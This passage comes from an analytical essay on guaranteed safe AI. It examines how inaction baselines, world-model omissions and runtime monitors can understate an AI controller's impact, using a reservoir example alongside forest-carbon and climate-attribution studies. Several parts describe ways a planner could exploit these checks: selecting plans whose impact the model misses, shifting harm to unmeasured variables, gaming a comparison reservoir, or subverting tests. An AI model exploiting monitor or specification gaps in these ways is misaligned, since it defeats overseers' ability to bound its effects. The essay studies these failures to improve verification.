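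The formal definition of a world model leads to this result unless the designer adds something. It assigns a set of possibilities to each state and action separately, so nothing in it connects the inflow after a release with the inflow after the null action. Researchers who study *robust Markov decision processes* call such sets (s,a)-rectangular. In these decision models, an imagined opponent called nature can pick any transition probabilities within a set. According to *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026), restricting nature's choices across actions makes the worst case less conservative but the problem harder to solve. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) discusses another restriction, in which nature must choose once and for all instead of choosing again at every step. This second restriction doesn't change the table, because the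 worst cases already use the same extreme inflows every day.

A specification that requires both trajectories to have the same inflow is a statement about pairs of runs, which computer scientists call a hyperproperty. Dalrymple and colleagues explicitly allow specifications to include hyperproperties and causal counterfactual queries, so their framework can express this requirement. But sharing one inflow assumes that the controller's actions leave the omitted world unchanged, and the seeping dam breaks this assumption. With a shared inflow, the verifier would prove an impact limit of 10 cm, although the true impact is 15 cm. If the verifier allows for a release shifting the inflow by 0.5 cm a day, the limit rises to exactly 15 cm.

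The same choice arises in models that use probabilities instead of fixed ranges. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) calculates how far a counterfactual probability can vary when all we know is how likely each outcome is under each action. Suppose the reservoir ends the day high with probability 0.5 if the controller releases water and 0.8 if it idles. Today it released water and the level ended low. With no further assumptions, the probability that idling would have led to a high level is anywhere between 0.6 and 1. Over ten such days, the probability that idling would have led to a high level every day could be anywhere from 0.006 to 1.

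Lally and colleagues narrow such ranges with assumptions about how outcomes are linked across actions. One assumption is that observing an outcome can't make it less likely in the counterfactual. A low level has a probability of 0.2 when the controller idles, so after a low level today, the counterfactual probability of a low level must be at least 0.2, and the range shrinks to 0.6–0.8. If wetter weather always means a higher level, the answer is exactly 0.6. Ordinary records can't confirm such assumptions, as in the reversed-weather example. The paper's bounds also apply when the data determine each probability only to within an interval.

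### Where the 0.5 comes from

The verifier can't derive the figure of 0.5 cm a day from the model, because that figure describes how releases affect things the model omits. Someone has to justify it with evidence from outside the model. The safety case depends heavily on this figure. With a budget of 20 cm on day 10, the controller passes if releases can shift the inflow by at most 1 cm a day and fails otherwise.

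A hydrologist could argue partly from physics. Releasing water downstream doesn't change how much snow lies upstream, and only a limited amount of water can seep through the ground under the dam. Engineers could also run a trial. Suppose the daily inflow varies randomly around its average by about 1 cm, independently from day to day. To estimate the effect of releasing water to within 0.5 cm at the 95% confidence level, they would need about 31 days with releases and 31 without, chosen at random. But a two-month trial shows only effects that appear in that time. If farmers respond to a wetter valley by drawing more water from the stream above the dam, the inflow might not change until the following year.

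Evidence like this can also extend the proof to the wetland without adding the wetland to the model. Suppose the hydrologist shows that each centimetre released from the reservoir changes the wetland's depth by at most 2 cm, and that the wetland can tolerate a change of 16 cm. The model does represent releases, so limiting the total release to 8 cm protects the wetland's depth. The controller would reach this limit on day 8. The proof still doesn't cover the water's temperature or salinity, unless someone supplies similar bounds for those.

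### The safety margin

A bound on the baseline's error can also correct a measurement. Let $D$ be the true difference between the real and no-action levels, and $e_B$ the error in the simulated baseline. The measured deviation is $\hat d = |D - e_B|$. If somebody can show that $|e_B|$ is at most $E$, then

$$|D| \leq |D - e_B| + |e_B| \leq \hat d + E$$

The true impact is therefore certain to stay within a budget $B$ if

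$$\hat d + E \leq B$$

For the model that omits snow, the error grows by 1 cm a day, so $E = 10$ cm on day 10. The real controller has a measured deviation of 0 and a true impact of 10 cm, which the margin covers exactly. The idle controller has a measured deviation of 10 cm, so the verifier has to treat its impact as possibly 20 cm, although its true impact is zero. The margin keeps the verifier from missing impact but also makes it reject some harmless behaviour.

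If both trajectories come from the model, $E$ must bound the *difference* between their errors. For an idle controller, the two trajectories are identical and the margin is zero. For the controller that may shift the inflow by 0.5 cm a day, the simulated deviation is 10 cm and the margin is 5 cm, which gives the 15 cm in the table above.

Where the environment amplifies differences, the margin soon uses up the budget. With an error of at most $\epsilon$ per step and a growth factor $L$, the margin after $n$ steps is $\epsilon (L^n - 1)/(L - 1)$. For $\epsilon = 1$ cm and $L = 1.1$, it is 18.5 cm on day 11 and 21.4 cm on day 12. From day 12 on, even a measured deviation of zero does not satisfy a budget of 20 cm.

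| New error per day | $L = 0.9$ | $L = 1$ | $L = 1.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | never | day 21 | day 12 |
| 0.5 cm | never | day 41 | day 17 |
| 0.1 cm | never | day 201 | day 32 |

The table gives the first day on which the margin alone exceeds 20 cm. For $L = 1.1$, making the model ten times as accurate delays that day by less than a factor of three. If the controller acts, the verifier must stop approving it sooner, because its deviation also counts against the budget. Suppose the simulated baseline is exactly right and the controller releases 1 cm a day. Its deviation then equals the margin, and the two together stay within 20 cm only through day 7. The verifier can't approve the controller after that, although its true impact stays within the budget through day 11.

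Dalrymple and colleagues illustrate model uncertainty by supposing that the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step. A policy that provably satisfies its specification in the model then satisfies it in the real world with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$ over $n$ steps. For $\epsilon = 0.01$, that is 90% over 10 steps and 37% over 100. This works for occasional failures, such as a gate that sometimes jams. But a model that omits a variable like snow is wrong on every day of the melt, so $\epsilon$ is 1 and the lower bound is 0, even if the error is only a centimetre a day.

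### Short deployments and runtime monitors

The margin grows with time, which supports Dalrymple and colleagues' suggestion to deploy a system for a finite period. At the end of the period, the system shuts down or moves to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. In the example with $L = 1.1$, the period would be 7 days.

The designer must then decide whether each renewal restarts the baseline. If it doesn't, gauge readings can't correct the no-action level, so the margin keeps growing and the renewal fails. If the baseline restarts from the current level, every period has a new margin and a new budget, and ten periods could add up to 200 cm of deviation without a violation. This is a stepwise baseline with week-long steps, so it needs a limit on the total deviation across periods.

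Dalrymple and colleagues also propose monitoring the system while it runs and disabling it if observations suggest that the world model is wrong. If shutdown would be dangerous, as in a moving car, a backup system would take over. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* includes such monitoring in its defence of the approach. Monitors can have guarantees of their own. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) builds on a method that automatically derives runtime checks from a model and proves them correct.

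A monitor for the reservoir would compare the gauge with the model's prediction for the controller's actual releases. If the model omits the snow, the gap between them grows by 1 cm a day, so a monitor that tolerates 5 cm raises the alarm on day 6. If the model allows any inflow from 1 to 4 cm a day, 3 cm is within the range and the monitor never raises the alarm. A wider set of possibilities makes the proof apply to more worlds, but it also makes the monitor less likely to detect anomalies.

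The monitor would also detect the seeping dam, because the leak lowers a level that the gauge measures. It can't detect harm to the wetland, because the model makes no predictions about the wetland that an observation could contradict. It can also miss errors in the no-action trajectory. When snowmelt doubled the valve's release, the predictions matched the gauge every day while the model showed only half the true impact.

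Stopping also doesn't undo what has already happened. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* notes that a fallback can recover from a violation if the actions that caused it had no permanent physical effect, for example when a monitor discards a bad command before it reaches the machinery. But an error in the world model shows up only in physical effects, so by the time the gauge shows the snowmelt that the model left out, six days of water is already in the wetland.

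### How planning selects for missed impact

Suppose the controller has to supply a town with an amount of water equal to 10 cm of the reservoir's depth. It can open the main gate, which lowers the reservoir by 10 cm, or drain a small lake. The model includes the water that reaches the town either way, but not the lake's level. The measured deviation is 10 cm for the gate and 0 for the lake, so a planner that minimises deviation drains the lake. The penalty makes the choice of plan depend on an omission that might otherwise never have mattered, and it moves the impact to a part of the world that nobody is measuring.

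Random errors have a similar effect, as in the choice between three gates, and the effect grows with the number of plans. Suppose every plan again has a true impact of 10 cm, and the model's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 3 cm. The lowest estimate averages about 5.4 cm among ten plans and about 2.5 cm among a hundred. With a budget of 8 cm, a single plan passes by mistake about 25% of the time, but a planner choosing among ten finds at least one that passes about 95% of the time. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the general result from Jensen's inequality: when a decision is chosen to minimise an estimated quantity, the estimate for that decision is too low on average. Smith and Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006.

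Experiments with learned world models show the effect in robot planning. *CriticJEPA* (2026) splits a plan's predicted cost into its true cost minus the model's *optimism*, so a planner can lower the prediction by improving the plan or by finding one whose cost the model underestimates more. Across 720 planning problems, up to 90 rounds of optimisation kept lowering the predicted error, but optimism rose from 8.6 to 16.7, so the extra rounds mostly improved the prediction rather than the result. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) tested thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan from the same search had solved.

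These planners minimised the distance to a goal, not a deviation. The strength of the effect also varies. *Search or Scoring?* (2026) found that when a model's errors are small, planners fail because they never try the right action, so more search should help. When the errors are large, planners pick the actions that the model overrates most, and more search makes this worse. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared planners that follow gradients with planners that sample plans at random. All overestimated the return by nearly the same amount, about 2.1 points over short planning horizons and 2.5 over long ones. The method for estimating values was expected to produce some of this optimism, so search wasn't the only cause. *Back on Track* (2026) reports that keeping the search close to familiar actions reduces the exploitation of model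 errors but doesn't eliminate it.

The usual evidence that a model is good gives little protection. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, construct an example where the benefit of a treatment rises steadily with the dose up to 0.99, then falls to zero at a dose of 1. A straight line fits the data almost perfectly, with a mean squared error of about 0.3% of the squared maximum benefit. But the line keeps rising, so the optimiser chooses a dose of 1, where the model predicts 99.5% of the maximum benefit and the true benefit is zero. Fitting a second model on separate data doesn't expose the mistake, because it would be the same straight line. More generally, *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) explains that optimisation concentrates on errors that are rare in the training data and hardly affect average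 accuracy.

Bastani and colleagues also simulated a programme that assigns refugees to cities, in which no assignment could beat a random one. Using the standard method, they still estimated employment gains of about 60%, similar to the 22–75% in published studies. Real programmes may still work, and researchers behind one of those studies have since developed estimates that don't depend on such a model. Of 55 papers on data-driven decisions in the journal *Management Science*, 53 relied on a model to evaluate the decisions it had helped to choose, and 35 of those used exactly the same model for both. Guaranteed safe AI has a similar risk if the planner searches in the verifier's own world model. Wang and colleagues warn that when a system and its evaluator share data or representations, both can fail in the same way.

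A specification that can be fully satisfied, as Dalrymple and colleagues require, partly relieves this pressure. Under a deviation penalty, the planner scores better with each further centimetre of impact that the model misses. If the specification instead sets a budget of 20 cm, the gate and the lake both pass, and the planner has no reason to prefer the lake.

This works only if the budget leaves room for an ordinary plan. With a budget of 8 cm, the gate plan fails the check and only the lake plan is left, so a strict budget can cause the harm it was meant to prevent. The pressure can also return when the planner selects for reward. Suppose half of the possible plans have a true impact of 5 cm and half have 10 cm, with the same random errors as before and a budget of 8 cm. A planner that draws plans at random and accepts the first one that passes exceeds the budget 23% of the time. If the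 10 cm plans earn more reward, and the planner compares five of each and runs the most rewarding one that passes, it exceeds the budget 77% of the time. A budget fully relieves the pressure only if the task also defines how much is enough, such as a fixed amount of water for the town.

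## Testing simulated no-action trajectories against evidence

Engineers can't observe the no-action level once the reservoir controller has released water, but they can check the model's predictions in situations where that level, or something close to it, was recorded. Researchers who study forest conservation and extreme weather also depend on simulations of what would have happened under different conditions, and some have tested how wrong those simulations are.

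### Four tests for the reservoir

The quickest test is to run the penalty while the controller does nothing. Its true impact is then zero, so any measured deviation is spurious. Over ten idle days during the melt, the model that omits snow predicts a rise of 20 cm, but the gauge shows 30 cm, so the test reveals the full 10 cm baseline error. Random weather causes some deviation even when the forecast is perfect, so engineers should record whether each error is positive or negative and check whether the errors average zero. If daily errors are independent and have a standard deviation of about 1 cm, 16 idle days are enough to estimate the average error to within 0.5 cm at the 95% confidence level.

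When the model simulates both the plan and the no-action baseline, an idle plan has zero deviation however inaccurate the model is, so idling does not test the model.

Records from before the deployment contain a no-action trajectory. Engineers can fit the model to the earlier years, forecast the later ones, and compare the forecast with the gauge readings. This shows how the error grows over weeks or months without leaving the controller idle for that long. But it assumes that the valley still behaves as it did then. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that any empirical evaluation assumes test conditions are similar enough to deployment, and that powerful AI is itself likely to create unprecedented situations.

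The controller's gate stays closed in both of these tests, so they can't check the model's prediction of what a release does. Engineers can check it by switching the controller off on random days. Suppose the valve releases 2 cm whenever the controller asks for 1 cm. If the level rises by 1 cm on days with a release and 3 cm on days without, the engineers measure an effect of 2 cm where the model predicts 1 cm. Random timing stops the weather from influencing which days have releases. It also makes the trial harder to manipulate, because the controller can't predict the off days and prepare for them. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that it is hard for empirical tests to rule out a system that recognises a test and acts to subvert it.

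Switching the controller off for single days misses effects that last longer than a day. In the example where released water soaks the ground and makes the dam leak, the leak lowers the level by 0.5 cm a day, even on off days. The level rises by 1.5 cm on days with a release and 2.5 cm on days without, so the measured effect is 1 cm a day instead of the true 1.5 cm. The engineers would see that the model predicts a rise of 3 cm on off days, but they couldn't tell whether a leak or a poor inflow forecast caused the difference. If the ground dries in a week, they could switch the controller off for a month at a time and ignore the first week. An operator with many dams could instead choose at random which ones get a controller.

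The last test uses the level of a similar reservoir with no controller as the baseline, so it needs no simulation. If that reservoir also starts at 100 cm and rises to 130 cm in ten days, the controller's impact is 10 cm, whether or not any model includes snow. This works only if the two reservoirs are alike and the controller doesn't affect the second one. If the second reservoir is downstream and has the same surface area, the released water raises it to 140 cm and the measured impact doubles to 20 cm. A controller that could pump water between the two could also lower its penalty by making the second reservoir's level closer to the first's.

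The table shows which faults each test would find during a melt, if the model were right about everything else.

| Fault | Idle run | Forecast of past records | Random switch-off | Similar reservoir |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model omits the snowmelt | found | found if the records include a melt | found | found |
| Valve releases twice the command | missed | missed | found | found |
| Releases make the dam leak | missed | missed | found if the off periods outlast the leak | found |
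| Releases harm the wetland | missed | missed | found if someone measures the wetland | found if someone measures both wetlands |

Idle runs and forecasts of past records check the model's predictions, so they can only cover variables in the model. Random switch-offs and comparisons with similar reservoirs use measurements alone, so they can also reveal effects the model leaves out. For example, an ecologist with a depth gauge could discover harm to the wetland even though the model has no variable for it. None of these tests can detect a change in something that nobody measures, such as the wetland's salinity.

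### Forest-carbon credits

A forest-carbon project protects trees that people might otherwise clear and sells credits, each representing a tonne of carbon dioxide kept out of the atmosphere. Under the REDD+ programme, the number of credits depends on the difference between the deforestation that satellites observe in the project area and a forecast of deforestation without the project. The forecast is an inaction baseline, so the programme compares an observed outcome with a simulated one. Developers usually made the forecast before the project began, using past deforestation in a reference area, and kept it fixed for about ten years.

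West, Wunder and colleagues (2023), in *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work*, replaced these forecasts with observations of other forests in six countries. For each project, they placed 1,000 circles of the project's size at random across the country and kept those whose surroundings had been losing forest at a similar rate. They built a *synthetic control*, a weighted average of these areas that matched the project area's deforestation before the project began. They used later deforestation in the synthetic control to estimate what would have happened without the project.

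They also ran versions of two other tests. First, they built each control from the first half of the pre-project years and checked it against the second half, and 29 of 31 sites passed. Then they applied the method to areas that had no project, where any apparent effect is noise, and used the results to judge which projects' effects were significant. After dropping poorly matched sites, they found evidence of reduced deforestation at 6 of the remaining 26. Eighteen projects had published enough data to compare credits. The projects' own forecasts implied up to 89 million credits by 2020, but the synthetic controls supported only 5.5 million, or 6.2%. These figures come from the preprint. The version published in *Science*, *Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work*, reached the same conclusion.

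Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023), in *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*, called for the paper to be retracted or heavily revised. One objection concerns the satellite data. Let $R_d$ be the share of real deforestation that the satellites detect and $R_f$ the share of standing forest that they wrongly mark as cleared. If both rates are the same in the project area and its control, then

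$$\text{measured difference} = (R_d - R_f) \times \text{true difference}$$

For drier parts of Africa, an earlier study gives $R_d = 0.19$ and $R_f = 0.08$, so the measured benefit is 11% of the true one. For wet tropical forest, the rates are 0.83 and 0.002, and the measured benefit is 83% of the true one. This error affects both sides of the comparison, but it doesn't cancel because it multiplies the difference between them.

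They also object to how control areas were matched to projects. One project in the Democratic Republic of the Congo protects dense rainforest, all of it inside a logging concession. Three of its four control areas are mostly savanna, and none contains any logging concession. The matching also left out distance to roads, which an earlier review had found to be the most important driver of deforestation.

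Mitchard and colleagues' criticism of the held-out test applies to any simulated baseline. West and colleagues accepted a control if its error was below 0.5% of the project's area, but ten project areas had lost less than 0.5% of their forest before the project, so a control could pass with an error larger than the entire loss. The reservoir equivalent would be to accept forecast errors of up to 15 cm because that is only 5% of the dam's height, even though the controller's impact is 10 cm. Mitchard and colleagues applied two stricter tests. The error had to stay below 20% of the project area's own deforestation, and the typical error in the second half of the records had to be less than five times that in the first half. Only 6 of 30 areas passed both. Removing one filter from the matching procedure also reversed the result for seven areas. A Colombian project went from 7,000 hectares less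 deforestation than its control to 2,500 hectares more.

These are good reasons to distrust the estimate for any single project. They don't show that the projects' own forecasts were right, and Mitchard and colleagues accept that some projects may have issued too many credits. Correcting what they describe as calculation errors raises the supported share only from 6.1% to 9.8%. Several of them work for the company Space Intelligence, and one lists among his affiliations an advisory group at Verra, which runs the standard that certified the projects.

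Later studies with more projects give similar totals. *Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) evaluated 52 projects in 12 countries and found support for 13.2% of tradable credits. *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, 2026) combined six evaluations covering 44 projects. Most of the projects had reduced deforestation, but together they had claimed 10.7 times the reduction that the evaluations supported (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 26.5). Without the nine largest issuers, the ratio was about 4. These results aren't independent, because the six evaluations include work by West and by Tang, and West is one of Swinfield's co-authors.

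Swinfield and colleagues also checked the satellite objection. In 36 project areas, a public European dataset showed a median deforestation rate of 0.26% a year, while the projects' own maps showed 0.17%. If the public data missed deforestation that the projects' maps caught, its rate would be the lower of the two. This weakens the objection but doesn't settle it, because the 2023 study by West and colleagues used a different public dataset, and nobody could repeat the check in the reference areas, where the project documents don't report deforestation.

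The controls may also differ from the projects in some way that nobody recorded. If projects tend to protect forests under unusual threat, a control that looks similar will understate what they achieved. Guizar-Coutiño, Nicholson and colleagues (2026), in *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects*, examined how sensitive the results for 44 projects are to such factors and concluded that these factors are unlikely to account for all the over-crediting. According to Swinfield and colleagues, a hidden factor would need several times the effect of the strongest recorded one. Engineers could do a similar calculation for the reservoir. If comparison with a similar reservoir gives an impact of 10 cm on day 10 and the budget is 20 cm, the controller's true impact exceeds the budget only if its own reservoir naturally receives over 1 cm a day more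 than the other. Engineers may be able to rule out a difference that large without knowing what would cause it.

### Forecasting error and self-interest

The certified forecasts overstated deforestation, and therefore the projects' impact. This benefited developers, who had more credits to sell. A separate experiment helps show how much of the error comes from the difficulty of forecasting. Rau, Holland and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening the integrity of REDD+ credits*, chose 27 tropical areas that resembled project sites but had no REDD+ project. They treated each area as if a project had started there in 2011, then compared four methods' estimates of deforestation over the next ten years with satellite observations. This is an idle test because no project took place, so the observed deforestation is the no-action outcome.

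| Source of the estimate | Average size of error, percentage points a year | Variation between areas explained |
|---|---|---|
| The area's own deforestation, 2001–2011 | 0.90 | 13% |
| Similar land in the region, 2001–2011 | 0.88 | 50% |
| Land that resembled the area ten years earlier, 2001–2011 | 0.77 | 51% |
| Matched land, observed over 2011–2021 | 0.48 | 85% |

The last two rows use the same matching criteria and differ only in the period used for matching and observation. Rau and colleagues therefore attribute the gap between them to drivers of deforestation that changed over time. Unmodelled snowmelt would appear in the reservoir in the same way. Forecasts from an area's own past explained up to 70% of the variation over the first year but only 13% over ten years, so a short simulation was much more reliable than a long one.

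All three forecasting methods underestimated deforestation on average, which would have given real projects too few credits, whereas the certified forecasts overestimated it. The areas, periods and methods differ, so the contrast isn't proof, but it suggests that the difficulty of forecasting wasn't the only cause of the inflated credits. Swinfield and colleagues found that reference areas were easier to reach and less forested than the project areas they were meant to represent. Projects could also choose among several approved methods, and for most projects another method, or different settings for the same one, would have given a more credible figure. Both the developers and the certifiers had a financial interest in more credits.

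They also tried to separate these causes in 17 projects. The projects claimed to have reduced deforestation by 0.95 percentage points a year, but comparing them with matched controls gave an estimate of 0.18. Replacing the controls with the projects' reference areas raised the estimate to 0.64, but adjusting for differences between satellite maps lowered it to 0.35. They attribute the remaining gap to the forecasting models, but with considerable uncertainty.

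Matched land was also biased. In Rau and colleagues' test areas, it overestimated deforestation by about 0.3 percentage points a year, so a forest with no project would, on average, have seemed to benefit from one. That bias is larger than the 0.18-point reduction estimated from matched controls in the 17 real projects. It may not carry over to the project forests, which differ from the test areas. If it did, some projects that seem to have worked achieved nothing, and over-crediting was worse than the estimates suggest. Three of Rau's team hold posts at PACT, a charity that supports the development of carbon accounting methods, and the matching follows a method of the same name.

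### Extreme-weather attribution

Event attribution estimates how much human influence raised the probability of an extreme event, such as a heatwave. Researchers run a climate model many times with all known influences on the climate and many times with only natural ones, such as volcanoes and changes in the sun. The baseline is a world without human influence on the climate, and the comparison is simulated against simulated. If the event occurs in a share $P_{ALL}$ of the first set of runs and $P_{NAT}$ of the second, the fraction of attributable risk is

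$$FAR = 1 - \frac{P_{NAT}}{P_{ALL}}$$

If a heatwave occurs in 40% of the runs with human influence and 10% of those without, the fraction is 0.75.

In *Attribution of extreme weather and climate events overestimated by unreliable climate simulations* (2016), Bellprat and Doblas-Reyes generated many artificial simulations of varying reliability to study what happens when the simulated probabilities are wrong. They found that unreliable simulations tend to overestimate the attributable risk. Climate models are often overconfident, meaning their runs vary too little. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center, where both researchers worked, stressed that climate change has still been an important factor in recent extremes.

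The reservoir example shows why an error shared by both simulations doesn't cancel here. Suppose the level on day 10 averages 130 cm without the controller and 120 cm with it, with a standard deviation of 10 cm in both cases. The model predicts both averages correctly but gives a standard deviation of only 5 cm.

| Event | Model's spread | Probability without controller | Probability with controller | Attributable fraction |
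|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level below 120 cm | correct | 16% | 50% | 0.68 |
| Level below 120 cm | too narrow | 2.3% | 50% | 0.95 |
| Level below 100 cm | correct | 0.13% | 2.3% | 0.94 |
| Level below 100 cm | too narrow | almost 0 | 0.003% | almost 1 |

The average difference between the two trajectories is 10 cm in every row, so a penalty on the average level would be correct, but the attributable fraction is too high for both events. Ammann's example specification also limits a probability relative to doing nothing. If it caps the increase in percentage points, the effect of overconfidence depends on how rare the harm is. The narrow model overstates the increase for levels below 120 cm, at 48 points instead of 34, but misses almost all of the roughly 2-point increase for levels below 100 cm. Overconfidence can therefore hide an increase in the risk of the rare disasters that a safety specification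 is mainly meant to prevent.

Bellprat, Guemas and colleagues (2019), in *Towards reliable extreme weather and climate event attribution*, checked climate simulations against observed temperatures from 1960 to 2010. A reliable model's probabilities match observed frequencies, so if it gives many summers a 20% chance of being hot, about 20% of them should be. At one point in Sudan, observed temperatures fell outside the range of the UK Met Office model's runs too often, and by the model's estimate, a hot summer there was almost entirely due to human activity. The same fault appeared in other regions. Combining four models did not remove it, and neither did using a set of 100 runs, so the researchers suspected a flaw common to the models or the experimental design. Running more models does little to protect a verifier from a flaw the models share.

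Bellprat and colleagues then used methods from weather forecasting to correct the spread of the runs and the strength of the model's response. This lowered the attributable fraction in many regions, including the one in Sudan, but raised it in others, such as Central Europe and Brazil. They corrected the long-term trend only in the simulations with human influence, because no observations exist of a world without it. A reservoir engineer would have the same difficulty, because they could use the gauge to directly correct only the simulation of the controlled reservoir. Bellprat and colleagues don't say that anyone gained from the errors.

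### From baselines to penalties

Carbon accounting and event attribution provide evidence about simulated baselines, but not about what an AI planner would choose under a deviation penalty. The planner may compare thousands of plans against the same faulty baseline. Wang and colleagues warn that predictive accuracy alone can't establish that a system using a world model is safe.

The incentives also differ, because a seller of carbon credits earns more when the measured difference is large, while the developer of a penalised AI system benefits when it is small. A self-interested developer would therefore favour baselines that hide impact. The same releases gave deviations from 0 to 15 cm under the five definitions of inaction, so a developer who could choose the definition afterwards could probably stay within any reasonable budget.

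The side-effect experiments described earlier provide little evidence about baseline errors. Krakovna and colleagues used either an exact model or one the agents learned by trying the null action, and didn't deliberately leave anything out of the model.

A more direct test would give an agent a model that is wrong in a known way. In the sushi world, experimenters could remove the hungry person from the model that computes the inaction baseline. The real person would still eat the sushi, but it would stay uneaten in the baseline. If the penalty compares the real world with that baseline, the agent should knock the dish off the belt to keep the sushi from being eaten, as it did with the starting-state baseline. If the same model simulates both trajectories, the person is missing from both and the agent should have no such incentive. Varying how often the simulated person eats the sushi would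 show how large the model's error must be before the agent interferes again.

A second experiment could test whether a penalty redirects harm to omitted variables, as when the reservoir controller drained a lake that was missing from its model. The agent would have two equally short routes to its goal, one that breaks a vase included in its model and one that breaks a vase the model omits. Without a penalty, the agent has no reason to prefer either route. If it broke the omitted vase more often with a penalty, the penalty would have redirected the harm.
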